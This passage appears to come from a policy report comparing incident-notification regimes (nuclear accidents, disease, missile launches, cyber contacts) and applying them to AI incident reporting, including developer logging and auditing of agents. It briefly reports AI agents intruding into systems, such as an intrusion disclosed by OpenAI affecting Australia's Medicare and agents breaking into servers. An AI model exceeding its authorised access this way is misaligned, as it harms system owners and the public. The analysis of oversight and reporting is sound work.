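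| Disease outbreaks | Yes, SARS | Partly | WHO | Travel and trade bans | Partly; the United States left WHO |
| Missile launches, 1988 | No | Yes | No | Very little | Yes |
| Encounters at sea, 1972 | After collisions and a fatal crash | Yes | No | Little | Yes |
| Vienna Document | No | Yes, for large forces | No | Little in peacetime | No, it failed in 2022 |
| Biological returns | After a suspicious outbreak | Rarely | UN office that only collects them | Little | Yes, but with false returns |
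| Cyber contact points | No | Sometimes | No, only a directory | Possible blame | Untested |
| US-China military lines | No | Usually | No | Little | No, calls went unanswered |

Disasters made governments act quickly on nuclear accidents and disease, but several other arrangements began without a disaster. The radio rules have lasted because states gain from using them.

A neutral recipient helps a government that does not know whom to warn, and gives a small state somewhere to ask. It seems to matter less for whether an arrangement survives hostility between its parties. The missile notices and the naval agreement have no neutral office, and both have outlasted wars and the collapse of other treaties. Specialists run them and reveal little that the other side cannot already see.

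The failed telephone lines between Washington and Beijing also involved only two governments, so having few parties is not enough to make an arrangement work. Missile notices are routine, whereas officials have mostly tried the telephone lines when relations were already bad. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

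Disease reporting is the clearest case of governments suffering for honest reports. OpenAI has also suffered for its disclosure, which led to a parliamentary inquiry and strengthened the case for the AI safety law that Australia plans for 2027. Much of the criticism was about the delay, which gives the next company a reason to report sooner. However, a company that told nobody about a similar breach might have avoided criticism altogether.

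### Does notification work only where others can expose silence?

Much of the record suggests that states are more likely to share accurate information when others could discover it anyway. Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident on the day Sweden traced the radiation towards the Soviet Union. China refuses a launch notification agreement with the United States, but still gave notice of a Pacific missile test that American satellites would have seen. By contrast, the Soviet Union filed false biological declarations for years because nobody could check them.

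But the threat of exposure often fails to make a government give notice. In 2017 no government acknowledged releasing the ruthenium that detectors across Europe had found. Russia did not explain why its troops were around Ukraine in 2022, although satellites had photographed them. In both cases a government preferred being suspected to admitting anything, and exposure mainly helped the neighbours, who learned what they needed from other sources.

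Governments also give notice when they are not about to be found out. South Africa announced the Omicron variant because its scientists had looked for it. The Czech Republic used the European cyber network to warn other states about attacks on hospitals, which helped its partners and did it no harm. A government that shares the danger, or gains standing from the warning, does not need outside monitoring to make it give notice.

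The Medicare case supports both sides. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion even though Australia's systems had missed it and the company could perhaps have kept quiet. But the exposure of the Hugging Face attack led to that disclosure, since OpenAI searched its old runs only after the attack, when it had reason to expect more scrutiny.

The claim holds better for rivals than for governments in general. None of the arrangements between rivals compared here has worked reliably for long on events the other side could not observe. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because successful concealment leaves no record.

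For AI, records could partly replace satellites and air samplers. If a law requires developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs, an auditor or a court can later establish when a company learned of a breach. The documents tabled in Canberra provided similar evidence about the Australian government. They show how slowly the warning moved between offices, and that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

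### What could carry over now, and what is missing

Governments could copy three features without a treaty or a new institution: a contact office that they test regularly, a short first notice with later corrections, and the Vienna Document's 48-hour deadline for answering a question. Allies such as Australia and the United States could start with these.

American law does not yet guarantee that Washington would get the information it needs to give a prompt warning. Lee and Hedlin write that federal bills on AI incident reporting have stalled in Congress. The White House accord on superintelligence commits leading developers to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to report to regulators. A new federal task force is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, so its proposals would need to be backed by enforceable rules.

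Both governments also need people who can judge a report. The main US federal agency for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin. China has more regulatory power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Triolo expects an incident channel to need its own technical staff, in either existing safety institutes or new agencies.

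Other features need things that do not yet exist, such as an international body that rival governments trust and an agreed scale of harm. Finding patterns across companies would need a central office with access to their incident data, which Gomez and colleagues do not expect developers to share unless the law requires it. They also cite research finding that the developer is unknown in more than a third of recent incidents. Without such an office, a company whose agent breaks into a server will often not know that a competitor's agent used the same method a week earlier.
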